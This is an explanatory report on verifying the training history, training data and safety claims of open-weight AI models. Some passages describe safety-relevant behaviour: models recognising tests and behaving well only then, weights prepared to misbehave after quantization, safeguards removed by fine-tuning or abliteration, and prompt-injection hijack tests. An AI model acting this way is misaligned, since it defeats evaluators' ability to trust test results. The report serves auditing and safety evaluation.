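A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here, the trainer proves that running a certain training program on the committed data turned the starting weights into the released ones. To do this, the trainer translates every operation into equations and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them. The verifier sees neither the data nor the intermediate weights and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

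The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) lists published figures for earlier systems. Of these, Kaizen handled the largest model, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Each training step took 882 seconds to prove and 0.13 seconds to verify. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days.

Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. On a server with four graphics processors, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove with small added matrices and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could verify it in under 200 milliseconds. The proof can also show that the training data stayed within a limit, such as at most 5% medical examples, without revealing any example. Because proof systems work with whole numbers, training has to use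 approximate arithmetic, which made the model 2% to 3% worse at predicting text.

These times are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its size. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of a single forward pass, with no training, through models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used one graphics processor and a quarter as much text per example as Akgül and colleagues. Proving a complete training step in 16.8 seconds therefore suggests a much smaller base model or a proof that covers less of the computation. Liang and colleagues' own system handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves a finished model's test score, not its training.

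### Which releases each method can cover

| Method | Largest demonstration | What the verifier sees | What the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | No practical limit | The statement and the released files | The developer |
| Exact replay | 1.61 billion parameters (pretraining), 14 billion (LoRA) | Data and checkpoints | The auditors, and the randomness of the sample unless they check every step |
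| Trusted hardware | About 43 billion parameters, in a speed test | Signed reports and the expected program's hash | The chip makers and the attested program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 10.1 million parameters (full training), unstated size (LoRA) | The proof and a few public hashes | The cryptography, and equations that match the real training |

A frontier developer could already sign a build statement and publish the data root and checkpoint hashes for a run of any size. Hashing the full state took about 6 of the 28 seconds of a typical OPEN-1B step, but hashing only every hundredth step would add well under 1% to training time. The hashes would prove little on the day of release, but they would stop the developer from rewriting the run's history before a later audit.

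Exact replay of a frontier pretraining run is not currently practical. Few developers would accept a fivefold slowdown, and a single checkpoint of a model with Rio's 397 billion parameters would take about 4 terabytes in OPEN-1B's format. The developer would also have to show auditors the training data, which many treat as a trade secret. Trusted hardware avoids that disclosure and adds far less overhead, so it is the most promising route for large runs. For now, the evidence supports using it for training that fits on one server, but it has not been tested on runs across thousands of chips.

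Fine-tunes are much easier to verify, and they make up a large share of what people publish on model hubs. A LoRA fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one graphics processor, so an auditor could repeat the whole run in about the time the original took. Zero-knowledge proofs may become useful for fine-tunes on confidential data once someone demonstrates them on a named model of realistic size.

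A merge is even easier to check because its whole history is a short script, the parents' hashes and the proportions. Anyone with the parents' files can rerun it and compare the output. On-policy distillation, the last stage IplanRio describes for the final Rio, would be harder to check, because a verifier would have to reproduce the student model's answers exactly and either run the unnamed teacher model or trust a log of its assessments.

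## Checking claims about training data

Repeating a training run can confirm which files went into a model, but few developers publish enough to allow it. Most people with a question about training data have only the weights and whatever the model card says. The evidence they need depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence that would verify it |
|---|---|
| The developer used a source | A copy in the training files, or long passages that the model reproduces word for word |
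| The developer did not use a source | All the training files, proof that the developer used no others, and a search that recognises altered copies |
| The developer had permission | The licence, and evidence that whoever granted it held the rights |
| The developer filtered out harmful material | The filter's rules, the amount it removed, and a check of what remains |

Claims that a work is absent from the training data are the hardest to check. A novelist can show that a book was included by finding one copy in the training files. To show that it is absent, someone has to search everything the developer trained on, including the fine-tuning data, and know that the files are complete. They also have to recognise translations, badly scanned copies and long quotations in reviews. Text generated by another model makes this harder, because that model may have learned passages from the book.

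### When the training data are public

A few developers publish their training data, or the scripts to rebuild it, along with the weights and code. Two well-known families of these fully open models are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. Anyone can search their data for a book or a web domain and read the matches.

Ai2's OLMoTrace finds long passages in an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Searching trillions of words requires an index, and OLMoTrace's index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli,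 D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.5 seconds per query for this kind of search. It also notes that exact matching is sensitive to small changes, which matters for code because a model may reproduce a routine with different variable names.

Gurioli and colleagues' own system searches in two stages. A small neural network turns each code snippet into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a database finds the 100 snippets whose numbers are closest to the query's. Winnowing, an older plagiarism-detection method, then hashes short overlapping runs of characters, keeps some of the hashes, and ranks the 100 snippets by how many of these they share with the query. The researchers tested the system on 100,000 snippets, with some names in the queries replaced by random strings. The system ranked the true source about as well as Winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4%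 better for fragments of 60 or more. Training sets for code can contain billions of samples, so the system's accuracy at full scale is uncertain. A close match also does not prove that the model memorised that snippet, since many programmers write nearly the same routine.

The snippets came from The Stack v2, the public code collection used to train the StarCoder2 models. The collection draws on Software Heritage's archive and identifies files by SWHID, which anyone can compute from a file's content. A programmer can therefore check whether the collection lists a file's SWHID, and an auditor can fetch a listed file and confirm that it hasn't been changed. But a missing SWHID rules out only that exact version of the file, because an edited copy has a different SWHID.

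A published collection of training data is still only the developer's claim about what the model was trained on. Replaying the training run, as outsiders can with OPEN-1B, would expose any omitted data, and publishing a hash of the data before training would make an omission harder to hide.

### Testing a text against the model

When the training data are private, an outsider can use membership inference, which looks for signs that the model was trained on a given text. The usual signal is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token of the text. Training lowers the loss on the training text, but simple or widely quoted text has a low loss in almost any model, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on that text.

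One of the strongest tests, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), works out what loss to expect. The tester trains many reference models of the same design, each on a random half of a large pool of text. About half of these models have seen any given text, which gives one range of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not. The tester then computes

score = (likelihood of the suspect model's loss if it trained on the text) / (likelihood of that loss if it did not)

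Suppose the losses average 2.90 with the text and 3.00 without it, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect model with a loss of 2.92 gets a score of 1.35. If the chance that the developer used the text was 50% before the test, it is 57% after it.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well LiRA works on language models. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained on a single pass through their data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The largest model, with a billion parameters, scored 0.553.

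Repeating texts during training makes them easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the detection AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

A 140-million-parameter model had trained on 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in its training data. Half the texts in the pool were training texts, so a random selection of 1,000 would have included about 500. In a dispute where the developer had trained on only one in ten of the candidate texts, about 22% of the texts with scores this high would be training texts. Many verdicts could also change with the random order of the training data.

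These models are tiny by current standards, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack, which few claimants could do for a large model. Tests that need less computation are less reliable. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, note that existing methods often mistake unseen text for training text. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 by comparing texts from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones. Hayes and colleagues consider those results invalid, since a test can score well on such a comparison just by telling old text from new.

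Fine-tuning data are easier to detect because the base model can serve as the reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that found 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, an old and small language model, while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. An earlier method found 17.5% under the same conditions. This result is promising for open-weight derivatives, whose base models are often public. But if a publisher tested 10,000 articles and the developer had used 100 of them, the newer test would flag about 66 correctly and 99 wrongly. It would also miss about a third of the 100 used articles, so a negative result is weak evidence that an article was not used.

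To persuade a court, a claimant would have to show how often the test flags this particular text in models that never trained on it. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the text, which normally only the developer could do. *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, 2024) makes this argument.

If a model reproduces long, distinctive passages word for word, that is much stronger evidence. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues extracted pieces of copyrighted books from open-weight models in 2025. Even this does not show where the developer got the text, which may have come from a pirated library or from quotations on many websites. Most training texts cannot be recovered this way. Extracting the easiest of the 713 texts that LiRA identified correctly would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance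 of success.

### Whether the data were licensed

A licence claim is easier to check when the data come from a public hub, because the licence should be listed there too. But the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI datasets, reported in 2023 that many had no explicit licence documentation. Hosting sites also labelled some datasets as open to more uses than their creators intended.

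Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed licences further, from datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub. They selected chains in which all three items had one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences allow almost any use if redistributors include the licence text and copyright notices, so the researchers scanned each item's files for both:

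| Item | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the hubs' design is partly responsible, because GitHub users expect a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users choose a licence label for the card.

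The researchers warn that using a work without its licence text may fall outside the licence. For most datasets, the missing text seems more like poor paperwork than a refusal of permission, because a creator who chose the MIT label presumably meant to allow reuse. Anyone can also find the standard text of these licences elsewhere. A missing copyright notice is harder to fix because a user may not know whom to name.

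When datasets had both items, their copyright notices appeared in only 16 of 58 models trained on them. The rate was lower for models with both items, whose notices appeared in 121 of 2,104 links to applications. The search looked for the notice's exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, so it would have missed a credit worded differently. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on the data, and Jewitt and colleagues do not try to decide this. The absence of the notice from the other 42 models therefore does not prove a licence violation.

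The audit could include only models whose cards, or whose ancestors' cards, named a training dataset. It also could not check whether dataset creators had the right to grant the licences. For example, someone can scrape novels and label the collection "MIT" without the novelists' permission.

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of open models, to publish a summary of the model's training content, even when the data are private. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It has to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

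| Part of the template | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| General information | The provider, the model and any model it modified; the types of data, with the size of each in one of three broad ranges |
| Public datasets | The names of large datasets, with more detail than for private ones |
| Private datasets | Limited information on licensed data; names of other datasets only if they are publicly known |
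| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the collection period, the kinds of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Minimal information about data from the provider's own products and services |
| Synthetic data | The names of general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and a description of any others |
| Data processing | How the provider dealt with limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content |

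Smaller companies may list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000. The template does not cover individual works or the exact mix of sources, which the Commission left out partly to protect trade secrets. A novelist with a small personal website will probably not find it on the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about unlisted domains. The list also does not show which pages the developer used from each domain.

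The template requires more detail about lineage. A company that modifies a model enough to become the provider of the result must name the original model, and it has to describe only the data it added. If these rules applied to IplanRio, it would have to name Rio's parent models and identify or describe the "stronger model" it used for distillation.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

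On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects their documentation to be ready. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

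The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the provider used a particular work. It can therefore spot an empty field much more easily than a false answer.

### The summaries developers have published

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from other developers. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had published with Phi-4. They scored each document on up to 242 points, grouped into transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

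| Model and publisher | Transparency | Usefulness | A weakness they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Irrelevant information in some fields |
| Bielik v3 11B, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Sends readers to other documents for its public data sources |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | A missing field on synthetic data |
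| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole sections missing |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the EU summary, so the low score does not show that the company tried to comply and failed. The document is still of little help, because its answer to a question about the use of public data is that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information.

A summary can score well and still tell outsiders little about the training data. Bria AI, for example, reports using only licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data. SpeakLeash's Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so the Commission's rules require SpeakLeash to describe only the data it added. Without a summary from Mistral, readers cannot learn what the original model was trained on.

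One evaluator scored each summary and another checked the result, so the scores are not two independent judgements. The evaluators assessed the summaries, not the training data behind them. Apertus and SmolLM3 are fully open models, so outsiders can compare their summaries with the data.

### Claims that harmful material was filtered out

Some developers filter dangerous material out of their training data, such as texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the evidence that this works. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of such topics, but another found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Differences in how the data was filtered may explain the conflicting results. Model cards often omit these details, including how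 much data the developer removed. Without them, "we filtered harmful content" could mean that the developer blocked a short list of websites or carefully reviewed every document.

An auditor with access to the filtered data can read a random sample. If a sample of 3,000 documents contains nothing harmful, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all the documents are harmful. In a collection of a billion documents, that still allows for up to a million harmful ones. Running the developer's filter again would confirm that the developer applied it, but would miss the same harmful documents it missed the first time.

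Even a complete and accurate record of carefully screened data does not show that the model is safe. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

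## Checking safety claims

Developers usually base safety claims on tests of the finished model. A typical model card might report that the model gave harmful responses to 2% of test prompts. Nobody can check that figure without knowing the prompts, the exact weights tested and what counted as harmful.

### What the record has to specify

Someone who wants to repeat the test needs all of the following:

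| Item in the record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the tested weights | The result may belong to a different checkpoint |
| System prompt, chat template and sampling settings | The same weights may behave differently in a rerun |
| Test set and its version | A rerun may use easier or harder prompts |
| Grader, its version and its instructions | A stricter grader counts more responses as harmful |
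| Number of prompts, and counts of harmful and unusable responses | Readers can't work out the uncertainty |
| Evaluator and date | Readers can't judge who had a stake in the result |
| Tests planned and results left out | The published figure may be the best of many |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes close to such a record. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An appendix gives the number format, hardware, sampling settings, agent software and limits on output. Such details can affect scores, which were 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt from Z.ai that asks only for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. But the appendix has no hash of the weights, so if Z.ai replaced the files on Hugging Face, readers couldn't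 tell which version CAISI had tested.

The treatment of unusable responses can also change a score. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a compressed Llama 3.1 model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice exam when unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% when they were excluded. Either method is defensible, but readers need to know which one was used.

Omitted results are the hardest item to check. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that one laboratory tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and published the top scorer. The same practice would distort a safety claim. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions on separate samples of 500 prompts, and each version has a true harmful-response rate of 2%. The safest-looking version is more likely than not to score 0.8% or lower by luck.

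### How much a rerun can differ by chance

A test on 500 prompts only estimates the true rate. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0063, or about 0.6 percentage points

A rerun on 500 new prompts that gives 3% has found 15 harmful responses instead of 10. The standard error of the difference between the two results is about 1 percentage point. A gap at least this large would occur in roughly three out of ten pairs of tests on the same model, so the rerun doesn't refute the claim. A rerun at 6% would be more than three standard errors away and would need an explanation. To distinguish a true rate of 2% from 3% reliably, a tester needs about 3,800 prompts in each run.

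A rerun on the same prompts is more informative if the developer has published the result for each prompt. Suppose five prompts changed from safe to harmful and none changed from harmful to safe. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. If ten changed to harmful and five to safe, the number of harmful responses would still rise from 10 to 15, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

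Schnabl and colleagues saw this kind of variation in practice. With 500 prompts per benchmark, the same compressed model gave toxic responses at rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% on three hardware set-ups. They attribute the differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words. (No whole number of responses out of 500 equals 1.7%, so that rate probably has a different denominator. Publishing the counts would settle it.)

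Small safety tests are common because experts have to write the prompts. CAISI's set has 30 malicious hacking requests. Even if a model refused all 30, its true rate of compliance with such requests could be as high as 10%.

### Retesting open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer. Testers can also keep their prompts secret, which they normally can't do when they test a closed model through its developer's service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safety, because a provider can add filters around the model.

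Independent testing still has limits. Developers can train on published test questions, and some questions about biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, so evaluators keep many safety tests private, which means other people can't repeat them. Very large models are also expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes even at 8 bits each. TechInformed reports that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute ran only selected tests on it because of how it was hosted, which widened the margin of error in their estimate of its abilities.

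An updated grader could also judge the same response differently. This matters for CAISI's tests, which use AI models to judge whether a response fully complies with a harmful request. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping the raw responses and using an open-weight grader with a published hash. Some tests also carry legal risk. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and even set terms that hinder such research.

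An exact rerun of a test can also repeat a misleading result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, every honest evaluator who runs that test may get the same reassuring score.

### How independent results compare with developers' claims

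CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. For two of its 2026 evaluations, it set its own findings beside the developers' results:

| Model and subject | Developer's results | CAISI's results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About level with US models released two months earlier | About level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier |
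| GLM-5.2, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test |
| GLM-5.2, safeguards | None reported | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-development tasks |

The developers' individual scores seem to be accurate. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's and two of Z.ai's. The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI (2026) measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, the scores were 44% and 60%. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But CAISI is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check the larger gap.

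Z.ai had published no results for safeguards, hacking ability or agent security, so there was much less to compare on safety. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, but none of the public attacks CAISI tried could hijack it with instructions hidden in emails or documents. A harmful-response rate depends heavily on the prompts. In the cyber tests, the same model looked cautious when a request was plainly malicious and fully compliant when the request was a technical task.

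The results for Kimi K3 in July were similar. In CAISI's tests, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write working attacks on software, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks.

### Signed and attested results

An evaluator can put the whole record into an attestation and sign it. Signing takes almost no effort and stops a publisher from changing the score or moving it to new weights unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. If the evaluator also signs the list of planned tests and logs it before starting, readers can see which results are missing.

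Trusted hardware provides better evidence of what was run because it can sign a report of it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer sends encrypted weights to an isolated machine, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material. The machine runs the test and signs a statement that contains the score and the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The statement then goes into a transparency log.

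The paper's prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on an Amazon server without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper reports that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much to run, but its own prices ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the run on an ordinary processor without the protection.

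Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a protected graphics processor, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Trask and colleagues used such a processor to run unpublished safety prompts from the AILuminate benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. The pilot demonstrated the procedure, but they published no scores, so it provided no new information about the model's safety.

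The evaluators in the pilot also had to rely on Google to some extent. The non-profit AVERI ran the evaluation but couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own service signed and verified the hardware's report. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time.

Evaluators of an open-weight model do not have to keep its weights secret, so they can skip much of this negotiation. Attestation is still useful when the test questions are private, because it can show the public that the test ran on the published files and produced the stated score.

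### Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same facts without trust in a chip maker. The prover shows that weights with a given hash produced certain outputs, then that those outputs add up to the reported score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this on small models. Later systems are much faster:

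| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (2024) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | 0.7 MB |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per pass through the model | 183 kB |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

The nanoGPT proof also needed a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took only 2.69 seconds. The Llama figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which tested an existing system called zkLLM. At the Llama speed, 500 prompts would take 54 hours even if one pass per prompt were enough. At the speed reported for Gemma, a test with 500 answers of 300 tokens would take about 47 minutes. The Gemma figure would be worth confirming, because Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, took it from a vendor's blog post, and their other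 figures for proving a language model's output are slower, between about 0.30 and 0.94 seconds per token on a mix of hardware.

A proof of a safety score also has to cover the grading. Checking a multiple-choice answer adds little work, but if another language model judges the responses, the proof has to cover that model's calculations too. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert a model's weights to whole numbers or a similar format, so the proof applies to the converted model, which may behave slightly differently from the released one.

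Liang and colleagues prove only how well a fixed checkpoint predicts text that an auditor chooses afterwards. For a 13-billion-parameter model, committing to the weights took roughly half an hour, and proving the result for a 512-token text then took 131 seconds. The developer can't prepare for the test because the auditor chooses last, but predicting text well isn't a safety property.

For most open-weight releases, rerunning a public test is cheaper and simpler than proving its result. Proofs help more when people use the model through someone else's service, since they can ask the provider to prove that an answer came from the tested weights. South and colleagues note that even a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

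### Why a result belongs to one checkpoint

Any change to the weights can change a model's safety behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization each made models less safe. Fine-tuning can do this even when the developer means no harm. Deliberate attacks have undone leading safety methods in a few dozen training steps, and developers have publicly released thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

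The effect of quantization varies and can be hard to detect. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit model's toxicity rate of 2.4% was indistinguishable from the full-precision model's 2.6%. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on an exam, compared with 58.9% at full precision, although a shorter context may explain part of that gap. Before testing the 8-bit GLM-5.2, CAISI checked that it matched Z.ai's scores in science and mathematics. That is good evidence that the model kept its abilities, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses the same requests. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed that an attacker can also prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization.

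Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field from the training data gives fairly durable protection, while filtering out toxic text does not. A claim that a model lacks certain knowledge is therefore more likely to hold for its derivatives than a claim that it refuses certain requests. But a model without knowledge of biological threats was able to answer questions about them when researchers put the relevant text in the prompt.

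A derivative's model card should keep the parent's results separate from its own. For example, an entry could read "Parent model [hash]: 2% harmful responses on 500 prompts, tested by its developer. This version: not tested." An exact mirror has the same file hashes as the parent, so its card can reuse the parent's results if the system prompt and settings are also the same. A quantized or fine-tuned copy needs a new test. The publisher of a merged model can't estimate its rate by averaging the parents' rates, because a merged model can be worse than either parent.

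The most informative new test is to run the parent and derivative models on the same prompts and score them with the same grader. Any oddity in the grader then affects both models, so the difference between their scores is easier to interpret than a comparison with a figure from an old model card.

### Testing resistance to modification before release

Anyone can modify open weights, so a developer can test in advance what a hostile user could turn them into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model adversarially before release, and published the results in a separate paper. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten model families, taking the most-downloaded 2025 release from each of ten developers. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported such tests, though other developers may have run them without reporting them.

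CAISI didn't test modified versions of GLM-5.2. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. Users can also remove refusals by editing the weights, a technique known as abliteration.

A record that claims a model resists harmful fine-tuning should describe how this was tested. Developers of defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps. The outcome depends on the attacker's data, learning rate and method, so the record should list these along with the number of attacks tried and the computing time allowed. The attacker's costs also matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

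## How model cards, bills of materials and disclosure rules measure up

Few publishers describe their tests or training runs in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Most complete a model card and a few tags on a hub. Some releases also have a machine-readable inventory, and the largest developers have legal duties to document their models. These documents differ in how firmly they are tied to particular files and in whether anyone checks them.

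### Model cards and hub tags

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, and *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes it as the primary documentation framework for AI developers. On Hugging Face, the card has machine-readable fields, or tags, for facts such as the licence, datasets and base model, but the publisher can leave most of them blank.

Three studies have counted how often publishers fill in the tags:

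| Study | Models counted | Parent model | Dataset | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | All 1,922,385 on the hub | 29.6% | 7.1% | Not reported |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | 191,375 compact and derived models | 53.5% | Not reported | 46.8% |
| Erfan and colleagues, July 2026 | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | Not reported | 39.4% | 73.1% |

The percentages differ largely because the studies selected different models. Lu and colleagues searched for derived models, which have a parent to name, and Erfan and colleagues left out models with very few downloads. A fourth study, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), found that publishers of 317,133 language models had left more than half of the licence fields empty, and more than half of the fields for how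 a model was derived from its parent.

An empty parent tag can mean either that the developer trained the model from scratch or that the publisher didn't name the parent, so readers can't tell from the 29.6% figure how many derivatives have an undeclared parent. The dataset figure is easier to interpret because every model is trained on some data. Publishers named a dataset in only 136,890 entries.

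*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) also found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of this fall may come from users moving to newer kinds of model, rather than from developers becoming more secretive.

These figures don't measure whether the tags are correct. Rio's first card named Qwen3.5 as the base model, so its lineage information would have counted as complete in any of the studies.

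### Formats for inventories and histories

An AI bill of materials puts the same kind of information into a fixed structure that software can search. A company with hundreds of models could use these bills to find every model that descends from a flawed parent. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. In either format, a publisher can include file hashes and sign the bill, but both are optional.

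The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues published in 2024, rates how much of a model its developer has released. Its lowest class requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. The middle class adds training and testing code, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Developers rate their own models. The framework helps with provenance mainly because a model in the highest class comes with the material an outsider needs to check its history, but the rating contains no hash of the files.

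C2PA, the standard for signed media histories, can also describe models. A C2PA manifest contains hashes and a signature, and its list of "ingredients" can include parent models or datasets. CoSAI considered C2PA and SPDX as formats for model signatures but preferred the simpler in-toto statement, because both do more than a signature needs. Most C2PA manifests describe images, audio and video. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI attaches them to what its models generate. Such a manifest identifies the source of a picture but contains no information about where the model's weights came from.

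### What 97,940 generated bills contained

Erfan and colleagues measured what a bill of materials looks like when a tool produces it from a public model page. They started from 2,942,466 Hugging Face models, kept those with more than 100 downloads, and ran each through a free generator from OWASP, a software security foundation. The generator reads the card, tags and configuration and writes a CycloneDX file. The researchers then recorded which fields had a value:

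| Field | Share of bills with a value |
|---|---|
| Format, version and serial number of the bill | 100% |
| Name, type and package address of the model | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
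| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
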